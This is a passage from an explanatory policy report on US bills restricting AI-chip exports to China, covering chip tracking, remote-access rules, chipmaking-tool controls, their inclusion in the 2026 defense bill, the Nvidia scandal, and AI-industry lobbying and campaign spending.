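If Trump signed the bill in mid-December 2026, an 18-month ban would run until June 2028, leaving him seven months in office to decide whether to allow Blackwell sales to China. A ban without an end date would probably leave that choice to his successor.

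### Can the government track chips?

An early version of the Chip Security Act would have required exporters, within 180 days, to fit chips with a way to verify their location. The July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the deadline to a year and replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by," which seems to leave more room for software. The June 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) called for any mechanism that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. According to Eastland, the version agreed for the final defense bill would allow location tracking or inventory monitoring.

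These changes make the bill easier to comply with, because a company could use any method that worked. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometers of the server, so it could be in Malaysia but not in China.

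A slow reply is less informative than a fast one, because the chip might be far away or have a bad connection. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, although the missing replies would give inspectors a reason to visit. Tracking can't detect illicit renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

Nvidia and other companies argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Then, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the location of chips for US government audits.

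This is good evidence that tracking works for customers who cooperate, but little evidence that it works for smugglers, who have strong reasons to disable the software or feed it false data. The bill would be most useful if it made a chip's unexplained failure to report a reason to stop selling to its owner.

Industry groups also object that foreign buyers will distrust American chips. In a September letter quoted by Roll Call, they argued that even "creating the impression" of deeper US government control was harmful. Nvidia now has a harder time making that argument because its own software would help the government audit foreign customers. A legal requirement might worry foreign buyers more than a company's policy, but it would also apply to Nvidia's competitors.

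### Rented chips

For years BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. BIS restricted remote access by rule anyway in November 2026. A company could argue in court that the rule goes beyond existing law, and a statute would mostly remove that argument.

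The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would let the Commerce Department require a license for remote use of chips when that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). But it would not force the department to require licenses, so an administration that wanted Chinese companies to rent American chips could choose not to require them.

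New provisions in the AI OVERWATCH Act are meant to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centers. The White House added them in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. They would make the bill much stronger, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could otherwise rent them in Malaysia.

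A Chinese company could still rent through a front company, so the provider has to know who its customer is. A June 2026 bill from Representatives John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would require US cloud companies to check whether certain foreign customers are using American data centers to train AI models. Gottheimer said that adversaries should not be able to "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy," according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026).

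### Machines and allies

The MATCH Act would have the Commerce and State departments negotiate with countries that make chipmaking machines to get them to adopt export controls similar to American ones. If a country refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies. US export rules can cover foreign machines that contain American parts or technology.

The most important foreign supplier is ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print tiny circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch government objected to the bill on ASML's behalf. ASML has told investors that China will account for about 20% of its 2026 revenue, so the bill could cost the company a lot.

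The version agreed for the final defense bill loosens one rule and would let companies such as ASML service restricted machines already in China with US permission. Earlier text would have banned this servicing. American officials could offer permission in negotiations, but granting it would help keep Chinese factories running. The machines need regular maintenance, so a strict ban could have reduced China's chip output fairly soon.

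Allies may well refuse, but the bill doesn't depend on their agreement. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking machines in 2023 after American pressure, so the negotiations have a reasonable chance of succeeding. The greater danger is that repeated threats would lead foreign companies to replace American parts, which would weaken the fallback each time Washington used it.

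### Do the lost sales matter?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that American companies need to compete in China. Sales there pay for research, and under the administration's policy the Treasury also collects 25% on chips such as the H200. In a November opinion piece, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to keep the defense bill from harming the AI chip industry.

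H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call. Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip there and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

These figures measure what Nvidia would lose compared with today, not compared with what it could earn if both governments allowed free trade. Khawam estimates that the ban would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips arrive. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of them to other buyers, so it would lose much less than the full value of the Chinese orders. Its losses would grow if supply caught up with demand.

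### Would China build its own chips anyway?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that export controls create a protected market for Chinese companies such as Huawei, and that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips. The mechanism is plausible because a Chinese developer that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Huawei's, and those sales fund the development of Huawei's next chip.

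The effect of export limits depends on how quickly Chinese companies could replace the missing chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By Khawam's figures for 2026, Commerce's rules would have allowed China to buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, about twice what all Chinese factories were expected to make. American sales could therefore have given China roughly three times as many new chips as domestic production alone.

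Huawei's chips were also well behind Nvidia's in performance. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power. These estimates are almost a year old, and Chinese production may have grown faster than expected. But they suggest a ban would hold back Chinese developers for at least a few years, even if it also helped Huawei.

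The Chinese government's behavior weakens Sacks's argument further. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy it. It later approved some H200 purchases but reportedly required buyers to take Chinese chips as well. Since Beijing protects its chipmakers even when American chips are available, it will probably keep building its own industry whatever Congress does.

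The MATCH Act is the sponsors' best answer to Sacks's objection. A chip ban creates demand for Chinese substitutes, but the act's restrictions on chipmaking machines make those substitutes harder to produce.

### Why put the limits in a statute?

The Trump administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, reversed the ban a few months later, and agreed in December to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Warren argues that Congress should set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks between the administration, China and technology executives. With a statute, chipmakers and foreign governments would also know what to expect after the next summit.

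The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and the president's authority over chip exports comes mostly from laws Congress passed. In 1998, for example, Congress moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department because it was worried about technology reaching China. Sacks nevertheless replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the AI OVERWATCH Act an attack on the president's authority.

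A more practical objection is that a fixed ban can outlast the reasons for it. Khawam would prefer that even the best chips go through a review like the one for arms sales, but with no emergency waiver, so that policy could change with the technology. This would bring back the problem with Qinghe's H200 order, where a president who wanted the sale could let it go ahead unless two-thirds of each chamber opposed him.

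Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, has proposed the opposite default in H.R. 5022. According to Congress.wiki, the bill would, with narrow exceptions, bar any shipment of advanced AI chips to China unless the Commerce Department approved it after a security review and Congress passed a joint resolution allowing it. The president would have to win a vote for each sale, so Congress would no longer need to pass a measure to stop one. Since Congress rarely finds time even for bills that most members support, the bill would effectively ban almost every shipment.

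## Attaching chip rules to the annual defense bill

Sponsors of chip-access bills have tried two years in a row to pass them as part of the annual defense bill, the NDAA. In December 2025, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final text. A year later, negotiators agreed to include three chip bills, even though neither chamber had passed a defense bill containing them.

Congress has enacted a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than six decades, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*. A chip rule attached to the bill needs no separate floor time. To stop the rule, members usually have to vote against the whole bill, including the troops' pay raise, and a president would have to veto all of it. Baker McKenzie's *US Senate Passes Defense Policy Bill* calls the NDAA a frequent vehicle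 for trade rules.

### Who can keep a measure out

Normally each chamber passes its own defense bill, and the leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiate a compromise that both chambers vote on. In 2026 those leaders were Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith and Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, a Republican and a Democrat from each chamber.

A formal conference committee can meet only after both chambers have passed a bill, and its rules discourage adding anything that neither chamber approved. Negotiators often skip the committee and write a new bill. They can then add almost anything that party leaders will accept, or drop a provision that one chamber has passed.

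The Armed Services committees have no jurisdiction over export controls, so by custom the defense bill's negotiators ask the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees before adding a chip rule. Neither chair has a formal veto, but a chair they ignored could fight the bill on the floor. The negotiators also expect other committees to stay out of military policy in return for this deference.

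A proposed addition to the defense bill can fail if the defense negotiators, a party leader or the chair of another committee objects, and the White House can persuade any of them to do so. One determined opponent may be enough, because the negotiators have hundreds of other provisions to settle and want a bill that will pass quickly. The talks are private, so no recorded vote shows who objected.

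### How the GAIN AI Act came out in 2025

The Senate passed its defense bill by 77 to 20 on 9 October 2025 (Ripon Advance, *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA*, 2025). The bill contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have put US chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Senators had also added the FIGHT China Act by voice vote, which limited US investment in sensitive Chinese industries (LaRoss, *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*, 2025).

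The Armed Services committees released the final text, more than 3,000 pages long, on 7 December, as O'Connor reports for the Taiwan Security Monitor. It included the investment limits but not the GAIN AI Act. The House passed the bill three days later by 312 to 112, the Senate followed on 17 December, and Trump signed it the next day. The Senate's final vote was again 77 to 20, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025), so dropping the GAIN AI Act does not seem to have reduced the bill's net support there.

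The negotiators do not appear to have publicly explained why they removed the provision. The Hill (2025) reported that the White House had resisted it, and Eastland reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, led the effort to remove it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters at the Capitol that the bill was "detrimental" to the United States.

Opponents also argued that supporters exaggerated the risk of a chip shortage at home, according to an October 2025 article on Mondaq. This is an odd reason to fight the bill so hard, because if American buyers could already get all the chips they wanted, a rule putting them first would have blocked few sales. Exporters would still have had to certify each sale, though.

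The White House had a stronger reason to object because the GAIN AI Act would have put conditions on Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China, which the administration agreed to allow in December 2025. Yet the administration's own rules for the H200 included limits tied to sales to US customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). The White House could evidently accept such limits if it wrote them itself and could change them later.

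### The China measures that survived

The investment limits became law as the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which codified the Treasury Department's existing restrictions on American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI systems. According to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), the act also extended the restrictions to supercomputing and hypersonic systems and authorized $150 million to carry out the new rules.

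The final bill also kept government money from going to blacklisted Chinese biotechnology companies. Congress did all this while the administration was softening its language on China to protect a trade truce, according to AP's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill*. Fear of upsetting Beijing therefore does not explain the GAIN AI Act's removal well, unless negotiators thought chips were much more sensitive than investment.

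A better explanation is that the investment limits had a powerful sponsor and no comparable opponent. Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, said he had fought for the China provisions, according to Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China,' focusing on chips, AI*. The article still called them the FIGHT China Act. The limits also built on rules that Treasury already enforced. The GAIN AI Act would have changed the terms of sales that the president wanted to allow, and the most valuable company in the chip industry opposed it.

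The sponsors could have offered to let the president waive the priority rule. That might have satisfied the White House, but a president who wanted to sell chips to China would have used the waiver, and the law would then have done little.

### From a House committee to the Senate amendment

The 2026 effort began in the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On 21 January the committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2, with one member voting present, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). It approved the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 on 26 March and the MATCH Act by 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills.

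The January vote was lopsided even though the White House's David Sacks had publicly opposed the bill. The activist Laura Loomer told lawmakers to "kill the bill" and warned that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, could one day use it to approve chip sales to China. Her warning was weak because the bill let Congress block a license but not grant one. Mast, the bill's sponsor, dismissed such criticism as Nvidia's "lobbying talking points."

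Mast also said that his revised text drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration. Agencies often give such help to bills they do not support, so it was not an endorsement. But it shows that officials were helping to shape the bill in January, long before the Nvidia scandal that autumn.

In June a coalition asked Congress, in a letter organized by FDD Action (2026), to put chip controls in the defense bill. Later that month Mast and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, filed the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security texts with the House Rules Committee as amendments to the House version of the bill. The House passed that version in July by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It had no comparable chip provisions, Kasanmascheff reports, so neither amendment made it into the bill.

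The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version in June by 18 to 9. Senators then put the three chip bills into a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill assemble for the full chamber to adopt. By mid-July the amendment included a ban on sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, shortened from two years to 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The amendment's version of the MATCH Act was stronger than the one the House committee had approved.

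The Senate never reached a vote on this amendment. On 14 July, the motion to begin debate on the defense bill failed 50 to 46 because it needed 60 votes. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the military budget. The vote followed party lines except that John Thune, the Republican leader, voted no so that he could bring the motion back later, according to *US Senate blocks $1.15 trillion defense authorization bill* (Guldogan, 2026).

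In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House-passed defense bill with the Senate committee's text, and on 23 November the chip ban was still only a proposed amendment. Yet in November the Korea Times reported that the Senate version "already includes" all three chip bills, and Jeffries described it similarly.

| Text | Stage it reached | Chip bills included |
|---|---|---|
| House bill (H.R. 8800) | Passed the House in July | None of the three |
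| Senate committee bill (S. 4784) | Approved in committee in June | Apparently none; senators proposed adding them later |
| Senate manager's amendment | Proposed in July, never adopted | All three |
| Final compromise | Leaders agreed on the chip bills by 3 December; text not yet released | All three |

Jeffries's description was reasonable as shorthand, because negotiators can treat a manager's amendment as the Senate's opening position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent to the negotiators in October, commented on parts of the amendment along with the two main bills. But the 2026 chip bills had less formal support than the GAIN AI Act had in 2025, when the full Senate passed a defense bill that included it. Inclusion in one chamber's bill evidently matters less than whether anyone powerful objects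 during the final talks.

### How the Nvidia scandal affected the votes

US officials already suspected Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, of diverting chips to China when the scandal began on 29 October 2026 with a New York Times report about Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang. American intelligence officials considered her a Chinese asset, according to Lau and colleagues. China denies the allegation. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after pressure from Trump.

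The government's handling of Megaspeed mattered more to the chip bills than the affair did. The Times reported that Commerce Department agents had investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until the day Huang got his job back. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even so, the case made it harder to argue that Congress should leave chip exports to officials.

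Trump's intervention also made the White House look less neutral about what Nvidia should be allowed to sell. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, cited the reinstatement as a reason for Congress to act on chips. On 12 November, the day Huang resigned, three Republican House chairmen had jointly called for passing the MATCH Act and three other export-control bills through the NDAA, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

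Few members appear to have changed sides because of the scandal. Senators Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and Pete Ricketts used it to call for action, but they were already sponsors of the bills. Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had warned the administration about smuggling and remote access "from the start."

Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* speculated about a veto-proof majority for tighter controls, but no vote had tested whether one existed. The scandal probably did more to discourage opponents from defending Nvidia than to win over new supporters.

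Huang then answered House members' questions behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Mast afterward accused him of "willful blindness" about national security, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day, and lawmakers said he had contradicted Huang.

On 3 December, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang, Scott gave the last consent that the chip bills needed. At the hearing he said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Huang told him that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Scott had already consented to the bills, so this admission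 can't have persuaded him. The House interviews might have influenced him, and so might the prospect of questioning Huang on national television while blocking bills meant to stop the smuggling.

### Why the outcome changed

Mast and Scott chaired the two committees responsible for export controls in both years, so a change of chairmen can't explain the different result. Several other things did change:

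- **The election.** Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January.
- **Leaders' support.** Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both backed adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Schumer had been one of the senators who introduced the MATCH Act in April.
- **Administration input.** The White House added provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act, and officials gave technical feedback on the MATCH Act. Neither step amounted to an endorsement.
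- **Softer text.** The ban on the best chips became shorter, companies got more choice in how to track chips, and toolmakers could seek permission to service restricted machines in China.
- **Nvidia's position.** The company had stopped shipping H200s to China and was trying to show that it took smuggling seriously.

The change at the White House fits the evidence best. In 2025, the White House helped remove a chip provision that the full Senate had passed. In 2026, it helped write one that neither chamber had passed, and the negotiators kept it. Eastland points out that administrations usually lobby for last changes during the final talks, so a White House that wanted to remove the bills had an opportunity.

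Part of the reason may be that the new provisions conflict less with the administration's own policy. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so banning their sale to China would mostly write his stated policy into law, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have restricted sales he was about to approve. In November 2026 the Commerce Department had already begun to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers, so the new provisions on that subject would require less change in policy than they would have a year before.

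By July, three months before the first Times report on the scandal, a House committee had approved all three 2026 bills and senior senators had agreed to put them in the defense bill. The scandal is still the more popular explanation, but Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) overstates its role in arguing that the bills had stalled for more than a year until Huang's affair made Washington pay attention. The GAIN AI Act had also had broad support shortly before negotiators removed it, however, and the scandal may well have kept the 2026 bills from being removed too, because it made a quiet removal on Nvidia's behalf much harder to defend.

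Negotiators' decision to keep the MATCH Act suggests that leaders wanted a package on China and not just a response to the Megaspeed scandal. The bill mainly affects companies that make chipmaking machines, such as the Dutch company ASML, which had no part in the scandal. It also had the closest committee vote of the three bills, and the foreign minister of the Netherlands, a US ally, said on 25 November that his country was focused on making sure it did not pass. If anger at Nvidia had been the only thing moving the bills, negotiators could have dropped the MATCH Act and kept the other two. Instead, they accepted it with a concession on servicing machines.

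The election's effect is hard to separate from the scandal's, since the vote came five days after the first Times report. The election did make delay less attractive to Republicans who wanted milder rules, because Democrats could write a tougher version in 2027. But Democrats had influence over the defense bill before the election. They already had enough Senate votes to block it in 2025, and they had shown in July 2026 that they would use them.

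The softer text probably helped a little. An 18-month ban costs a chipmaker less than a two-year one, and the change on servicing addressed one of the toolmakers' main complaints. However, the Blackwell ban was already shorter by July, and people familiar with the final negotiations told Eastland that the bills had changed very little. Such small concessions seem unlikely to have persuaded determined opponents to consent.

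No explanation can be certain, because there are only two years to compare and so much changed at once. The most likely explanation is that the White House had less reason to fight these bills than the GAIN AI Act, and that the scandal and the election then made fighting them politically riskier. The negotiators also left out a fourth bill, the BLADE Act. Lawmakers had circulated language from it, but Eastland names only three bills as part of the agreement.

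### The argument for a clean bill

Tiahrt, a former congressman, argued in November that Congress should leave chip rules out of the defense bill. He cited his own vote for the 1998 satellite rules as a warning. Those rules, part of that year's defense bill, put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US arms rules. Tiahrt expects chip buyers to avoid American chips for the same reason.

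The satellite case is a good argument for making export rules easy to revise. Congress did not let the president loosen the satellite rules until the defense bill for fiscal year 2013, about 14 years after imposing them. Attaching a rule to a must-pass bill helps a sponsor get it enacted, but does not guarantee that Congress will fix it later. A ban that expired after 18 months would at least force Congress to decide again.

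Tiahrt also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The earlier figure is already well above the 200,000 that a US official expected Huawei to make in all of 2025, so the two counts may measure different things. If Tiahrt's figures are right, Chinese buyers have more alternatives than Congress heard in 2025, and a ban would hold them back less. But Huawei grew this fast before any of the three bills became law, so leaving them out of the defense bill would not stop its growth.

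The MATCH Act raises different problems, and members have little chance to debate them in a defense bill. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, an older type common in cars and consumer electronics, according to the Hindustan Times article. New limits on chipmaking machines would stop China from expanding that production and could make these chips scarcer worldwide. Chinese makers of these machines have raised their share of the domestic market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, and a ban would bring them more customers.

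Supporters reply that the machines also make AI chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC uses them to make Huawei's processors, though only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%. The low yield is evidence that existing controls have made Chinese production expensive, and that limiting more machines could keep it expensive. A narrower rule aimed at factories that make advanced chips would hurt car companies less, but China could move machines between factories.

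The procedural complaint is fair when applied to the full House and Senate, where members will probably have to accept or reject thousands of pages at once, without a separate vote on any chip rule. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee debated and approved all three bills, which is more scrutiny than many additions to a defense bill get.

### What remained on 6 December

Scott's consent on 3 December settled whether the negotiators would include the chip bills. It did not make them law. Eastland reported that leaders expected to release the defense bill as soon as that week, and the available reports to 6 December do not show either chamber passing it. Four steps remained:

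1. The negotiators release the final text. Until they do, details such as the length of the Blackwell ban could still change.
2. The House passes the bill. The July version got through by four votes, so leaders will probably need Democrats if many Republicans dislike the compromise.
3. The Senate passes the same text. If opponents insist on a vote to end debate, all 53 Republicans would still need at least seven Democrats.
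4. The president signs it or lets it become law without a signature.

In 2025 the last three steps took 11 days from the release of the text. If negotiators released the 2026 text on 11 December and Congress kept to that pace, Trump would sign the bill on 22 December. That would be 12 days before this Congress ends, which leaves enough time to pass the bill but not to resolve a long dispute.

The most serious disputes over the bill are unrelated to chips. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a law firm analysis in Legal 500, identified total military spending as the hardest issue in mid-November, followed by Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the NDAA and the separate defense spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December.

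On 5 December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still urging Congress to approve a $1.5 trillion military budget, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Twelve senators wanted leaders to remove provisions that would expand military cooperation with Israel. One of them, Warren, may have to decide whether to vote against a defense bill that contains her chip ban.

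## Industry lobbying, campaign money and public opinion

Nvidia's quarterly lobbying spending reached a record in the summer of 2026, and by December congressional leaders had agreed to three bills that would limit its sales. A year earlier, when it was spending less per quarter, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, as Nvidia wanted. Lobbying may have mattered in both years, but the amount spent is a poor guide to the results.

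### What companies report spending

Organizations that lobby the federal government must report every three months how much they spent, which subjects they lobbied on and which parts of the government they contacted. They don't have to divide the total among bills or disclose which side they took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a subject's appearance in a filing doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a proposal.

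Most of the 2025 totals in the table below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reported higher 2025 totals for Alphabet and Microsoft than that report did, according to Raw Story. The figures for April to June 2026 come from Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). For July to September, Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) gives only the usual quarterly levels for Google and Microsoft.

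| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million or $16.6 million | $5.3 million | Usually over $3 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million or $10.1 million | About $3 million | Usually at least $2 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| OpenAI | Nearly $3 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |
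| Anthropic | Less than $3.53 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |

Anthropic's 2025 lobbying figure is an upper limit inferred from its 2026 spending. *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts the company's spending in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million, and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reports that it spent more in that half-year than in all of 2025.

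The six companies paid for 324 lobbyists between April and June, about three for every five members of Congress. The companies with the most at stake in these bills are not the biggest spenders. Meta spent more than five times as much as Nvidia on lobbying in 2025, but it also lobbies on subjects such as content moderation, privacy and children's online safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all clients that year. That total includes work on data centers, jobs and other subjects, so only part of it can have been for work on frontier safety or chip exports.

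Published totals also differ because people count spending differently. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from a watchdog group, put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier. Infobae added up the companies' own filings and got $5.79 million. It attributed the gap to accounting, since Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. Those definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why two sums of the same reported totals would differ. POGO more likely added the fees that outside lobbying firms report, which a company's own total should already include. If so, $5.79 million is the better figure.

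### Did Nvidia spend $5 million against one bill?

Senator Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and its number of lobbyists from four to 34. Banks's figures match the 2025 totals, which cover all of Nvidia's lobbying that year, not only its lobbying on the GAIN AI Act.

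Most of the fight over the GAIN AI Act took place in the second half of 2025. Nvidia spent $3.3 million on lobbying in those six months, $1.9 million from July to September and $1.4 million from October to December, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Some of that must have gone to other subjects. In 2026, for example, Nvidia also lobbied on 6G networks, quantum computing and competition policy. The company probably spent well under $3.3 million on the GAIN AI Act, but the filings don't allow a more precise estimate.

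Nvidia could also influence the debate through the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025. A former association official told CBS News that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had come to dominate the group, and that Nvidia had stopped it from acknowledging national security concerns. CBS News put the cost of this wider campaign at nearly $10.5 million. Its 2025 totals for Nvidia and the association add up to only about $6.8 million, so the larger figure may cover several years.

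Teter sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick several times a day, two people told CBS News. Huang had also built a close relationship with President Trump and spent months pressing the administration to allow H200 sales, Lau and colleagues report. Spending figures hardly measure this kind of access, because a phone call costs almost nothing. Although Banks overstated the money, access probably helped Nvidia more.

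The company has a clear reason to pay for both. Even without the H200, it made $2.4 billion in quarterly sales in the China region, about 1,100 times its highest quarterly spending on lobbying. With that much at stake, lobbying is worth paying for even if it rarely works. High spending is therefore good evidence that a company cares about a subject but weak evidence that it got its way.

### Companies want different laws

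Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." POGO reported in the same article that some companies favor more oversight. Anthropic has set itself apart by supporting tougher rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), and it has put tens of millions of dollars behind candidates who agree.

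In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect an established company from its competitors. Regulation can have that effect, since a large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a startup can't. But this is a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act, which puts its heaviest duties on the companies with the most revenue and spending.

Chip exports divide the industry differently. Nvidia loses sales when Congress restricts exports, but the same restrictions could leave more chips for American AI developers and slow their Chinese competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for strict chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). UA.News reports that Anthropic lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act in the third quarter of 2026, so some of the AI companies' record lobbying spending probably supported bills that could reduce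 Nvidia's sales.

OpenAI's position is less clear. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have opposed state AI rules, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the government ease regulation in return for companies' cooperation, Exame reports. By the summer of 2026 it was lobbying on safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information.

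An AI company needs Congress for the antitrust request. Competitors who agree to share safety findings or delay a release could be accused of collusion. The executive branch can promise not to sue them, but private parties could still sue, and a later administration could change its mind. A statute could protect the companies from both risks.

Few of these companies oppose all federal legislation, but they disagree about whether it should mainly add duties or mainly remove those imposed by states. In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord with Trump that did not rule out regulation. By December it was still unclear how much outside oversight they would accept, according to AP.

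### The rival campaign groups

Companies and executives also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants one national framework with light regulation, while Public First wants stricter oversight. Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, works with three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

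Most of the results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports Anthropic's share of the donations.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action |
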